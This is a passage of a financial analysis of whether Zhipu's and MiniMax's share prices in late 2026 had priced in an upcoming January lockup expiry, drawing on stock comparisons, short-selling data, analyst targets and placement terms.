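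US restrictions are harder to classify because their effect on Zhipu depends on what is restricted. Limits on advanced chips raise costs for Chinese developers, but limits on access to American models have helped Zhipu. On 13 June, news broke that Anthropic was barring users outside the United States from its best models. Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to everyone that afternoon, and its shares peaked nine days later.

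Both stocks could fall a long way because their valuations were high. Lee had argued in June that the companies' financial results never fully supported their share prices. That month, 虎嗅 put Zhipu's value at about 500 times its annualized recurring revenue, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 22 times for Anthropic. Using the same revenue figure, Zhipu was still valued at about 113 times revenue on 22 October.

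That revenue figure was largely out of date by October, though. Zhipu was worth about 29 times the US$1 billion of annualized recurring revenue it was targeting by the end of the year, while MiniMax was worth only about seven times the same target. MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about US$120 million, nearly four times the year before, with a net loss of US$358 million. Such a low multiple for a fast-growing company suggests that many investors didn't believe the target.

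MiniMax's market value also complicated its plan to list in Shanghai. According to 虎嗅, as a Cayman company it needs a market value of either 200 billion yuan, or 20 billion yuan plus official recognition that its technology leads internationally. By 22 October it was worth about 48 billion yuan, so it needed the recognition to qualify. 虎嗅 had described in June how a lower share price could make the Shanghai listing less likely, which would lower the share price further.

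### What "priced in" would mean

Investors may ignore a risk that newspapers report, or price in only part of it. Suppose Zhipu would trade at HK$460 without the lockup expiry, and the extra shares will eventually lower the price by 5%, to HK$437. If the stock trades at HK$460 in October, investors haven't priced in the expiry. At HK$450, they have priced in part of it. At HK$437, they have priced it in fully, and the expiry itself should cause no further fall on average.

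Nobody can observe the HK$460, only the actual price, which also moves when new models are released and when the market falls.

The size of the fall is therefore poor evidence. The American internet stocks most like Zhipu fell by 4% to 7% around their lockup expiries. On a HK$460.80 share, that would be HK$18 to HK$32, or about 1% of the HK$2,519 Zhipu had lost from its peak, which is too small to see on a price chart. The effect could be much larger if scarcity of shares was still holding the price up, as it surely was in June. But then part of the discount would come from the shares released in July and sold since, rather than from the January expiry.

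### Against similar stocks

The cleanest test of the expiry's effect on Zhipu's share price would be to compare Zhipu with a similar company that has no expiry ahead, but no such company trades in Hong Kong. 吕 and 刘 noted in July that Zhipu and MiniMax were the only two developers of general-purpose models listed there, and Moonshot is private. The Hang Seng Tech Index is a poor substitute because its other 28 members are a different kind of company, as 岑智勇, an analyst quoted by 李隽, pointed out. The index fell roughly 14%, from about 4,500 points in late June to 3,849 on 22 October, while Zhipu fell 85% over about the same period.

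MiniMax is the closest thing to a control for Zhipu, because most of its outside investors became free to sell in July and its January release is small compared with its float. If investors were valuing Zhipu lower because of the January expiry, its shares should have done worse than MiniMax's after the July expiries. The table starts from the closing prices on 17 July, which TechWeb's *智谱跌超28% MiniMax跌超15%* (2026) gave as HK$1,107 for Zhipu and HK$216 for MiniMax.

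| Period | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July to 22 October | −58% | −26% |
| 22 October to 20 or 23 November | −30% | −39% |
| From then to 7 or 4 December | +6% | About +40% |
| Whole period | −69% | About −37% |

Zhipu did much worse than MiniMax overall, which is consistent with the January expiry weighing on its shares, but the gap is far too wide for the lockup alone to explain. Zhipu also started from a much higher valuation, about 610 times its 2025 revenue in mid-July against about 120 times for MiniMax, so it had more to lose when investors stopped paying for distant growth. It also sold new shares in September, which MiniMax did not.

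The timing also doesn't neatly fit the idea that Zhipu's price included a discount for January. MiniMax fell further than Zhipu between late October and late November, as the expiry approached, and its jump in early December coincided with rumours of a new model. The comparison gives some support to the idea of a discount, but doesn't show how large any discount was.

### Short sellers and borrowing costs

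If pessimists can borrow shares cheaply and have already shorted many of them, the price probably reflects their view of the January expiry. That wasn't so in May, when Zhipu shares were still very expensive to borrow.

The latest detailed short-selling figures are from August. On 14 August, the day Zhipu released GLM-5.3, investors sold 885,200 of its shares short, worth HK$1.16 billion, the most since 9 July. They also sold 1.55 million MiniMax shares short, after more than a week of daily totals above one million. These figures come from 新浪财富汇's *港股AI大模型股解禁后为何集体跳水* (2026), an explainer compiled from other outlets' reports.

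The Zhipu sales equalled about 1.4% of its float at the time, and the MiniMax sales about 0.6%. Both figures cover a single day, and some sellers may have bought the shares back within hours. The sales also came just before a large fall that followed a lukewarm reception for GLM-5.3, which is a more obvious reason to short Zhipu in August than an expiry five months away.

Applying this test to January would require the number of shares still sold short in November and December, and the current borrowing fee. Banks and brokers quote those fees privately, and the May figures are too old to use, so the test is inconclusive.

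### Analysts' target prices

Analysts' July price targets were far above any price either stock reached in the autumn. On 22 October, Zhipu closed 77% below JPMorgan's target of HK$2,000, and MiniMax closed 70% below Citi's target of HK$533.

Those gaps don't measure a lockup discount. Analysts usually base a target on a revenue forecast and a multiple they think reasonable, not on the number of shares that can trade. JPMorgan set its target six months before the expiry, when the date was already public. It argued that the market had largely priced in Zhipu's revenue guidance, but not the possible growth from letting others run GLM-5.2.

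Brokers' later opinions also turned on products:

- **JPMorgan on MiniMax.** It cut its rating to neutral on 15 June because the company hadn't produced a leading Chinese model since M2.
- **Daiwa on Zhipu.** In August it described GLM-5.3 as an update of GLM-5.2, with the same 753 billion parameters, and warned about pressure on prices.
- **Goldman Sachs on Zhipu.** It called the same model a major leap for Chinese AI and kept its neutral rating.
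- **Deutsche Bank on Zhipu.** It began coverage with a "buy" rating around the start of December, as 窦 reported when the shares rose more than 10%.

Deutsche Bank's buy rating is the most useful of these for January because it came only five weeks before the expiry. The bank presumably expects any pressure from the lockup to be bearable or short-lived. It may also be looking a year ahead, in which case a fall in the shares in January wouldn't make the rating wrong.

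In their published arguments, none of these brokers explicitly says it lowered its price target by a given percentage because of the January supply.

### The terms of new share sales

Investors who buy a large placement have to think about who else may sell soon. If they fear the January expiry, they should ask for a bigger discount, so the terms of a deal are a better test of that fear than a target price.

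In July, MiniMax gave buyers a smaller discount than Zhipu did, although many more of its early investors had just become free to sell. MiniMax's share price had already fallen sharply the day before, so it probably reflected some of the expected extra supply before the discount was applied. A small discount alone therefore can't show that investors were relaxed.

Zhipu's September deal came less than four months before the expiry. Its bonds convert at 25% above the placement price of HK$714, the same premium as on MiniMax's July bonds, even though Zhipu had a much larger release ahead.

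These professional investors may have thought the January expiry was already in the price, but bond buyers who hedge care less about a fall. The investors were also badly wrong about what the shares were worth, since Zhipu traded at less than half of HK$714 by late November.

Neither company appears to have made a large placement in October or November, so it is still unclear what terms investors would accept for a large block of Zhipu shares at around HK$350, weeks before the expiry. If Zhipu or an early investor sells such a block in December or January, the discount will be better evidence than anything from July.

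### The case that the risk was already in the price

The law fixes the January expiry date, the press had reported the 40% figure since May, and the July expiries made every professional investor in these stocks pay attention to lockups. Zhipu's shares then fell much further than MiniMax's, as one would expect given its larger upcoming release. By December, some of the investors most afraid of January had surely sold.

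Other investors had good reason to wait until after the expiry to buy. 沈萌, a director at the advisory firm Chanson, told 吕 and 刘 in July that expected lockup pressure would speed up the fall in Hong Kong's AI stocks. If investors behaved the same way in the autumn, some of the January expiry's pressure on prices came early because buyers stayed away.

Manycore's lockup expiry in October also gave Zhipu shareholders good reason to prepare for January. The Hangzhou company, which markets itself as a specialist in "spatial intelligence", had 1.6 billion shares come out of lockup on 19 October, or 92.64% of the company. Its stock lost more than half its value that month.

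### The case that it was not

Manycore can also be used against this view. Its expiry date was just as public as Zhipu's, yet 证券时报 reported that the shares kept falling after the 19th, even though management promised the next day not to sell for 12 months. If the price had already reflected the release, it should have made little difference. Manycore is an extreme case because it released more than 12 shares for every one already free to trade, against 2.1 at Zhipu. Its revenue had also grown only 1.5% in the first half, and the whole market was falling that week. But it is recent evidence from the same exchange that investors can be unprepared for an expiry even when they know the date.

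The toymaker Bloks shows how strongly the market was reacting to actual sales by insiders. On 22 October its shares fell by more than 20% at one point after a member of its controlling shareholder group sold 1.56% of the company for HK$251 million. A 20% fall from the sale price would reduce the company's market value by over HK$3 billion, about 13 times the value of the shares sold. The shares fell this far even though Bloks is profitable and growing by about a third a year. If Yan sold a similar stake in MiniMax, investors might well react more to the news that he was selling than to the number of shares.

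American evidence supports this, since share prices there also fell around lockup expiry dates that were known in advance. Investors know when Zhipu's early holders can sell but not how many will, and they could not tell from what happened in July.

The rest of the case comes from how the shares fell in October. They dropped after a weak model release, after a rival released a strong model, and on a day when the whole market was down. Commentators usually explained those falls without mentioning the lockup. It could have made each fall a little worse, but there was another explanation for every period that autumn in which Zhipu fell.

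Zhipu's share price probably reflected some of the January risk by early December. Showing that it reflected all of the risk would take evidence that didn't emerge in the autumn, such as a large block sold at a small discount, or low fees for borrowing the shares with few new short sellers. There is even less evidence for MiniMax, especially if an October release made its price harder to interpret.
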